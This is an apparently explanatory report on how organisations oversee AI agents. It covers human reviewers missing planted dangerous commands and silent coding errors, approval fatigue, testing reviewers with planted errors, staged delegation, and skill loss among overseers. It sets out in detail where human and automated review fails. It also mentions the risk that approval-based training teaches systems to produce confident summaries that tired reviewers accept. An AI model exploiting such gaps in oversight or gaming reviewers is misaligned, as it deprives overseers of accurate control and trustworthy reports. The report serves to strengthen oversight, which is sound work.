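| High | No | Low | A person approves each action against the original documents | Paying a non-refundable deposit set by a contract |
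| High | No | High | A person decides; the agent gathers evidence | Settling a dispute over a large contract |

Live monitoring supplements the other forms of oversight for any agent that works quickly or for hours at a time. An automated reviewer can replace some human checks in the low-stakes rows and provide an extra check in the other rows.

Medium-stakes tasks are left out because the grades alone don't determine which form of oversight suits them. If a £3,000 order of fish for a wedding goes wrong, for example, the hotel loses the money and the dinner is ruined. Prior approval would prevent some mistakes, but if the chef doesn't answer by noon, the supplier will sell the fish to somebody else. One manager might require approval despite that risk, while another might let the agent order alone from two trusted suppliers and call the chef only if the price looks unusual. The better choice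 depends on how often the chef answers in time, how often the agent gets the order wrong, and how much a ruined wedding dinner would matter to the hotel.

People may also disagree about whether a light check on every case is better than a careful check on a few. With four hours a month, the purchasing office could look at all 1,000 orders for about 14 seconds each, or at 48 orders for five minutes each. Fourteen seconds may be enough to notice an order for 10,000 towels, but it isn't enough to compare an order with its quote. The office should use the quick check only for obvious mistakes, and software could probably catch most of those.

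## Checking that human reviewers catch errors

A company can require a person to approve every risky action and still stop very few mistakes, because approval only helps if the person notices the mistake. People tend to accept an automated system's proposals without looking for evidence against them, which researchers call automation bias. They also tire of answering harmless requests and start approving them unread, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

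### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on code with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

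Human reviewers refused only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

In this study, the testers had refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode, the automated reviewer, missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

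In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Users can also avoid the prompts, and 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about system commands.

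Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and less idea of what was normal. Each saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people are consistently good reviewers. The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. An accountant who knows her company's suppliers could do much better than 13.6%, but the company shouldn't assume so without testing her.

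Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

### Rules that send the decision back

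If people are poor at answering repeated prompts, they might do better by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's requests, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

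One group approved or refused each action. Another decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven excess ones. The remaining participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

The share of excess actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower among people who wrote rules than among those who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

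When an "ask" rule referred an excess action to a participant who had earlier said the assistant should never take it, the participant still approved it in 24 of 56 cases. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so reviewers' own reports are a poor measure of how much control they have.

Yan's study can't show why the people with rules approved more. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions. The simulation also involved no real money or private data. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group that wrote rules, but leaving them out gave a similar gap of 25 points.

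The two experiments produced very different catch rates:

| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 professional testers | 113 people without software backgrounds |
| What they judged | Computer commands | Everyday actions described in plain language |
| Unwanted actions | One per session, clearly dangerous | Seven of 18, beyond the request but sometimes useful |
| Stopped by people deciding case by case | 13.6% | 59.6% |
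| What the automated reviewer did | Blocked the action | Allowed the action or referred it to a person |
| Stopped with the automated reviewer in use | 89% | 53.9% |

People may have done better in Yan's study because unwanted actions were common, the descriptions were clear or the session was short. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Some of Yan's participants may also have wanted the lounge pass, in which case approving it was not a mistake for them.

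Yan's model correctly referred all seven excess actions to people, who then approved 46% of them. An automated reviewer that only refers suspicious actions still depends on the person who receives them, whereas one that blocks them does not. A company should therefore block outright any action it would never want, and ask a person only about actions that could reasonably be approved.

### Errors that pass the obvious checks

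Reviewers can see a dangerous command in the prompt, but silent errors are harder to find because the result looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and in the other two contained an error that the tests did not detect. The instructions included a warning that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

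Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results. When they missed an error, 79% of the confidence ratings they gave were four or five out of five.

Most of them did try to check the work. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily have exposed the mistake, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have done so, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent error:

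| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more errors in other ways, such as reading the code directly. The largest drop-off was between making any check and making a relevant one. Telling reviewers to "check carefully" is therefore unlikely to help much. It would be better to tell them which mistakes to look for, such as a refund that does not reduce the balance.

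Skill at the underlying work seemed to help reviewers. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although one group had only six people and the other seven. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that needs someone to review its agent's bookkeeping should probably choose a good bookkeeper over someone experienced with AI agents.

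### Why a clearer display may not be enough

Reviewers often complain that agents produce too much to read, so a better display might help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined this with a web-browsing agent in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the initial study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Half of the affected participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

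The researchers then compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a reasonable process can still include an error such as a wrong price.

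The last study tested a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Overall accuracy was 77.1% instead of 72.9%, too small a difference to count as a meaningful gain in a study of this size. But people who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 out of seven instead of 3.6. The display put green ticks beside requirements the agent reported completing, even when the report was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

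With only 12 participants, the gain in speed could also be due to chance. A company that buys a new review screen should measure how many errors its staff catch with it, because faster and more confident reviewers may be no more accurate.

### How experienced developers supervise agents

Laboratory tasks may make people more or less careful than they are at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

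Some developers reviewed the agent's work thoroughly. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Others used shortcuts. They took a good plan as a sign that the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. When they did not know a programming library, they tended to trust the agent because they had no basis for disagreeing.

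One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are right, since different models often make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with having too much to review. That seems fair, but passing tests and plausible plans also misled people in the experiments. Interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. The sample was also narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when the developers were delegating small tasks, so the findings may not apply to supervising agents that now work for hours.

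### Why reviewers stop looking

Rare errors are hard to catch because reviewers learn not to expect them. If an agent is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer sees about 49 correct results for each mistake, so approving without looking is nearly always right. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. One correct result may be enough to make people relax, but only six people contributed those 11 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

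Habit makes this worse, because reviewers approve harmless and dangerous commands with the same click. After 50 prompts, the testers in Anthropic's study were clicking almost automatically. Uninformative prompts give people little reason to slow down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts did not contain enough information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains.

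Seeing the agent's answer first can sway a reviewer, as it can staff who decide the correct answers for a test. Suppose a hotel guest writes, "Please move us to the week after." The agent moves the booking from 3 May to 10 May and explains that the guest wanted to come a week later. A reviewer who reads this explanation first will probably accept it. If she had read the whole correspondence first, she might have noticed that the guest was replying to an offer of 10 May and meant 17 May.

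A reviewer also needs enough time to find the evidence, and comparing a booking with a long correspondence takes more than five seconds. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower review catches more errors.

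### More work than people can review

Suppose the hotel group's booking agent makes 2,000 changes a day and a person has to approve each one. At 30 seconds a change, the work takes

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds = 16.7 hours

One reviewer working a seven-and-a-half-hour shift without a break would have 13.5 seconds for each change. Three reviewers could share the work, but each would have to concentrate on it for more than five and a half hours a day. If the agent made twice as many changes, the company would need six reviewers.

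In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer. The company took ten months to reach the goal, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without writing a comment.

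The rates at which developers reversed or later fixed changes stayed flat. The code may have been good enough to need less human attention, automated review may have made up for the reduced human attention, or some errors may not yet have caused visible trouble. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, and the study did not plant errors to test whether reviewers would catch them. But the company measured its success by the number of completed changes, which could not show how reviewing had changed.

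Sending a person more cases could in principle make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 proposed actions by a coding agent, weighted towards difficult cases. In the simulation, a reviewer who has already checked *n* actions recognises the next dangerous one with probability

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the number she can check before she tires. If *C* is 25, she catches everything at first, then loses two percentage points with each further review until she catches only 20%. Sending her all 125 actions let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending her only the 64% that a model rated as riskiest let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions never reached her.

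Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. Turan proposes a study to measure how real reviewers of agents' actions tire. Until someone runs it, the simulation is a good reason for a company to test its reviewers at different workloads, but the company can't use it to decide how many cases to send them.

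### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Records of approvals and refusals can't show how many mistakes reviewers miss. If the hotel group's reviewers used to refuse 4% of the agent's changes and now refuse 1%, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether disagreement with an agent falls over time or as the work gets more complex. A fall can be a sign of a problem, but planting errors is a more direct way to find out whether reviewers are still looking.

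An organisation can test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to their normal queue and counting how many they stop. Suppose the company now sends its reviewers only 100 booking changes a day, or about 2,000 a month. Each month for three months, it adds 20 false changes, such as a cancellation for the wrong guest or a discount that the hotel never offered. The reviewers stop 24 of the 60.

Reviewers catch an estimated 40% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 53%. If only ten errors had been planted and reviewers had caught four, the interval would be 17% to 69%, which is too wide to be much use.

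The company can then estimate how many real mistakes its reviewers miss:

real mistakes in the queue ≈ real mistakes stopped / catch rate

If the reviewers stopped 16 real mistakes in a month, a catch rate of 0.4 means the queue probably contained about 16 / 0.4 = 40, and 24 of them went through. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to 55. Even in a month when reviewers stop nothing, some mistakes may have gone through.

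A company can test reviewers by planting mistakes in the agent's work, but only if those mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent errors, depending on the task, so a company could get almost any catch rate by choosing easy or hard examples. It should copy mistakes the agent has actually made, including some that were discovered only after a customer complained, and report the catch rates for obvious and subtle mistakes separately. It should also record when in the shift each mistake appeared.

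The software must prevent planted errors from taking effect even if a reviewer approves them. They should make up only a small share of the queue, because reviewers who see mistakes often may become more alert than usual. In this example, the planted errors raise the error rate from about 2% to 3%, which may already make the measured catch rate higher than it would normally be. Managers should also check how many correct changes reviewers refuse, since someone who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

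The company should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when. Anthropic's testers knew they were under evaluation and still missed most of the dangerous commands, so a general warning doesn't necessarily spoil a test. Afterwards, the company should show reviewers what they missed. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Nobody has yet shown that planted errors keep reviewers of AI agents alert for months.

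### Changing the reviewer's job

If reviewers catch too few errors, the company can give them fewer, larger decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. If the hotel group sends 100 of its 2,000 daily changes to a reviewer, she can spend three minutes on each and finish in five hours. For the other 1,900, the group has to rely on hard limits, automated checks and later sampling.

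The evidence for asking reviewers to approve fewer, larger decisions is mixed. People reject far more of Claude Code's plans than of its individual commands, and Turan's simulation supports making fewer requests. But in Yan's study, people who wrote rules answered an average of 11 prompts instead of 18 and blocked fewer excess actions. Reviewers can also miss the consequences of a larger decision. A manager who approves "move the conference guests to the other hotel" may not notice that the plan cancels the guests' airport transfers. The approval request should therefore list the consequences that are hard to undo.

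Another remedy is to have the reviewer make her own judgement before she sees the agent's. At the hotel, she would read the guest's messages and enter the dates she thinks the guest wants. The software would then show her the agent's dates, and she would investigate any difference. Doing the work twice would take too long for a program or a long report, but she could write down beforehand the conditions a correct result must meet, such as a balance of zero after a charge and an equal refund.

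"Cognitive forcing" measures make people think before they accept an AI system's help. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that these measures can reduce overreliance on AI advice. However, the participants were not supervising agents, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest trying the technique in future work. It also takes longer than reading the agent's answer, so a company might use it for high-stakes changes and a small random sample of the rest.

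A workload ceiling limits how many cases one person may review in a shift. The company can set it using planted errors. If reviewers catch half of the planted errors in their first 40 cases and a quarter of those in later cases, the ceiling should be about 40. The remaining cases must then wait or go to a colleague, because approving them automatically would leave guests unprotected. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest preventing fatigue by rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. The decline in Anthropic's study makes both ideas plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether a ceiling or rotation raises the catch rate.

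Reviewers must also be able to refuse without penalty. A hotel manager who judges them by how many changes they clear per hour gives them a reason to approve, especially if nobody traces mistaken approvals back to them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody give an approval they benefit from. The company could measure reviewers by how many planted errors they catch instead of by their speed, and count a well-founded refusal as good work even if it delays a guest.

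Refusing should take little effort, too. Some participants in the initial study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to propose an alternative, not only accept or reject the agent's suggestion. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets companies choose between asking a person for a simple confirmation and letting that person change the details before the action runs. With the second option, the hotel's reviewer could correct 10 May to 17 May herself. People probably refuse more readily when refusing is easy and safe, but these studies did not compare agent reviewers who faced a penalty with those who did not.

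## Extending, reducing and withdrawing an agent's authority

An agent that needs close supervision in its first month may need less after a year of good results, and more again when its model or its work changes. An organisation can therefore extend the agent's authority in stages. It should decide in advance what evidence would move the agent to the next stage and what events would return it to an earlier one, because a manager who sets these thresholds after seeing the results can explain away almost any error as an exception.

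### Four stages with fixed thresholds

The hotel group's purchasing agent handles about 1,000 orders a month. Suppose the company calls an error serious if it costs more than £1,000 or leaves a hotel without something it needs that day, and ordinary otherwise. It might set these thresholds:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Draft every order, while buyers place their own | 1,000 drafts with no serious error and at most 3% ordinary errors |
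| Prior approval | Place an order once a buyer approves it | A second buyer rechecks 600 random approved orders and finds no serious error and at most 2% ordinary errors |
| Sampled review | Place orders up to £2,000 alone, while a buyer checks 100 random orders a month | Six months with no serious error and fewer than five errors in each monthly sample |
| Independent action within limits | Place the same orders, while a buyer checks 30 a month and the purchasing system enforces the limits | None, but the company reviews the arrangement twice a year |

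By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 drafts without a serious error support a serious-error rate below about 0.3%, and 600 rechecked orders without one support a rate below 0.5%.

The recheck is necessary because reviewers miss many errors, so a high approval rate doesn't show that the agent is reliable. The second buyer should start from the suppliers' quotes.

Some steps should never reach the last stage. A person should approve any large, non-refundable deposit, however good the agent's record is. The agent can also advance for some kinds of order, such as towels, and not for others, such as fresh fish.

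### What sends the agent back

The company should also fix its response to each kind of setback:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious error | Stop the agent for that kind of order the same day, find the cause, then restart at prior approval |
| Five or more errors in a monthly sample of 100 | Return all orders to prior approval until somebody finds the cause |
| A new model version | Test it on stored cases and in a week's shadow run before it places any orders |
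| A changed process, such as a new stock system | Return the affected orders to a shadow run |
| Too few reviewers | Lower the agent's spending limits and postpone orders that can wait |

The threshold of five errors is a compromise, since a lower one would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. If the agent's true error rate is a steady 2%, a sample of 100 will contain five or more errors by chance about one month in 20. If the rate rises to 6%, the sample will reach the threshold 72% of the time, and the chance of missing the rise two months running is about 8%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the buyer recognises every one.

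Suppose the agent reaches sampled review in April, and July's sample contains six wrong orders, all for towels. The supplier has started selling towels in packs of 12, but the agent still orders as if they came in packs of 10. The agent goes back to prior approval even though the manager can explain every error. Once the company knows the cause, it can restore the agent's authority over soap and milk. Buyers continue to approve towel orders until the agent passes the 600-order check for towels again.

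Approving all 1,000 orders in advance takes 50 hours a month, whereas checking 100 for five minutes each takes about eight. The company therefore can't solve a reviewer shortage by returning to prior approval, but it can at least lower spending limits to reduce what an unchecked mistake can cost.

### The delegation register

A delegation register records what each agent may do, why, who owns the task and what the results have been. In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes one as part of a Human-AI Integration Framework for teams that plan their work in short cycles. A small team can keep the register as a table with five columns: the type of task, its current tier, its owner, the evidence and the date of the last review.

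In Tier 1, a person does the work with AI assistance. In Tier 2, a person reviews everything the AI produces, and in Tier 3 a person checks a sample. In Tier 4, the AI works alone within limits, and people handle exceptions and audit its work periodically. The team chooses a tier by rating how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has performed that task for them. An AI system that is new to a task counts as unproven, whatever it has done elsewhere. A task with severe consequences stays at Tier 2, even if it has the best ratings on everything else.

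To move up a tier, an agent must complete at least three cycles at Tier 1, five at Tier 2 or eight at Tier 3, with no critical errors. If a cycle lasts two weeks, reaching Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. The agent is demoted immediately after a critical error, after two cycles in a row with too many errors, or when the team can no longer check its work properly. Any team member can trigger the demotion without approval.

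Counting cycles can give false confidence when a team has few cases. A team that handles ten cases a cycle at Tier 3 and checks 20% of them, the starting rate Bara recommends, will have checked only 16 after eight cycles. Even if all 16 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 17%. Teams should therefore also set a minimum number of checked cases.

Bara argues that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more, so returning work to people must be possible "without friction or stigma". If a return counts as a failure, whoever proposed the delegation has a reason to hide errors. If anyone can trigger a return, though, an employee who fears for her job might do so without good cause. The hotel group could let any buyer return a step to people immediately, but require the step's accountable owner to review the decision within two working days.

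The register should also include the model version, the agent's permissions, the thresholds for changing its authority, the names of the people who would take over, and the date one of them last did the step unaided. Without the model version, nobody can tell which results still apply.

Bara proposes the framework but leaves testing it in real teams to future work. The only demonstration is an invented scenario about a six-person software team. The team finds a faulty test that its sampling had missed, raises the sampling rate from 15% to 25%, and moves documentation down to Tier 1. One developer says they haven't written a certain kind of test from scratch in three months, so the team schedules a cycle in which people write those tests without AI. The scenario illustrates how the rules would work, but it isn't evidence that real teams would follow them or make fewer mistakes. Bara acknowledges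 that the thresholds are estimates and that some teams will ignore the rules under pressure.

### What people do without fixed stages

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how people extend an agent's authority when they set their own pace. New users of Claude Code, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops) among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

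Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. People seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of calls on complex ones. About 8,000 of the actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

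The study covers only one provider, and a Claude model assigned the labels. The model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. But customers may review the work in ways Anthropic can't observe. Nearly half the tool calls, and almost all the use of Claude Code, were for software engineering. Software is unusually easy to test, so people may extend authority more slowly in law or finance. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real work.

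Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that new users supervise by approving each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests people can supervise less closely and still get good results.

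The opposite reading is that people become less cautious over time, and that turning the prompts off is the next stage of approval fatigue. The increase in interruptions doesn't rule this out. People using auto-approval can't refuse a bad action at a prompt and have to interrupt instead, so some interruptions may only replace refusals. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching dangerous mistakes. In 17% of cases, for example, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

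There are other explanations too. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may just have changed a setting they disliked. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up earlier.

Neither trend shows how many errors people caught. Researchers could test the two readings by planting the same errors in the work of new and experienced users. Until they do, a company shouldn't treat its staff's growing use of auto-approval as evidence that the agent deserves more authority. Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this argument, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that people interrupt less.

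### Why automation removes the practice people need

People who supervise an agent well may still lose the ability to do its work. Bainbridge made this argument in 1983 about operators who monitored automatic systems in industrial plants. Physical skills fade and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people rarely use them, so an experienced operator may lose proficiency after years of monitoring. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

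People who take over from an agent also need to know what is happening when they do. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act before she has that understanding. A buyer who takes over from the hotel group's agent would need to know which deliveries were late and which orders the agent had already sent.

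Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, where that was impractical, practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for such faults should teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Operators at one plant she knew of evidently wanted the practice. Managers had to be present on the night shift to stop them switching the process to manual.

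### Evidence of skill loss

The most direct evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

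The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. Doctors who hurried this step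 could have missed more adenomas without losing any skill.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they had stopped. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval includes a drop to roughly 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a substantial loss.

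Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had gone back to working entirely without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. The studies also used different AI systems and different measures of detection.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal that doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. The Norwegian trial, which isn't among the review's nine main studies, further weakens the case for lasting skill loss. However, the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies still performed every examination themselves. Neither study shows what happens when an AI agent takes over a whole step and people get much less practice.

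### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the effect extends to supervision, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They propose six kinds of remedy: making people think before they approve, choosing carefully which decisions need a person, monitoring how well people review, training them, limiting their workload, and giving the job to people with the right skills and incentives. For example, staff would regularly do the underlying work without AI and would sometimes choose whether to see the agent's answer. Before a high-stakes approval, they might have to say what evidence would change their minds.

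Managers could also check whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such checks are a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could misuse the data to judge employees' performance. Their paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test the remedies together on people who supervise agents.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person has to follow and authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The Norwegian trial gives some support to the more optimistic view, but its doctors regained full practice when the AI was removed, and staff who keep using an agent won't.

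Better explanations and logs would not fully solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they would help, but point out that judging an explanation takes the same skills that people are losing, and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. Better tools also cannot make up for an exhausted or unqualified reviewer.

A third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers train AI systems to behave as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training based on people's approval could make matters worse. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without reading them, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, the system may learn to produce more confident summaries. This risk is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not something they have observed.

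### The junior work that trains experts

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The hotel group could lose skills in the same way. Junior buyers used to learn by comparing quotes for towels and having a senior buyer correct their mistakes. If the agent takes all the small orders, the company saves money immediately, but when the senior buyers retire, it may have nobody who can judge whether a large contract is a good deal.

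Working alongside AI may not replace this training. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found growths in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 39.5% while using it. When they were working without it again, the figure was 36.3%, which was not a clear improvement on the start once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. This is weak evidence, because three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

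The company can reserve some orders for training. A junior buyer would choose a supplier before seeing the agent's choice, and a senior buyer would then discuss the result with her. Some of these orders should be easy, so that she learns what a normal one looks like. If an order takes 12 minutes by hand, 40 a month would take her eight hours, plus the senior buyer's time. The company should subtract this time from any time the agent saves. The colonoscopy studies don't show how many cases a learner needs, so the company has to test whether her unaided work is improving.

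### Testing whether people can take the work back

A company may have to take work back from an agent because the agent makes a serious error, the supplier's service fails, or the company regrets handing the work over, as some have in customer service. While the agent is still working well, the company should test whether it could take the work back.

The simplest test is to have staff keep doing some of the work. The hotel group could pick 50 orders a month at random for its buyers to handle without the agent, and compare their speed and error rate with their record from before it introduced the agent. If they get slower or make more mistakes, they need more practice. Random selection matters because buyers who receive only difficult orders will look worse than they are, and those who choose their own may pick easy ones.

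A timed handover drill tests whether the buyers can take over suddenly. The company switches the agent off on an ordinary working day without warning them. It records how long they take to work out which orders the agent has already sent, whether the next day's food orders go out before the suppliers' deadline, and how many mistakes they make. The company might require them to send every urgent order on time and clear the backlog within two days. Someone should be ready to restart the agent if a hotel is about to run out of food.

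The company should also test its written procedures by having a colleague who didn't write them use them to place five orders, without help from the author or the agent. One of the orders should involve a problem that the procedures don't cover. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence to fill the gaps. The company should store the procedures and suppliers' contact details somewhere that doesn't depend on the agent.

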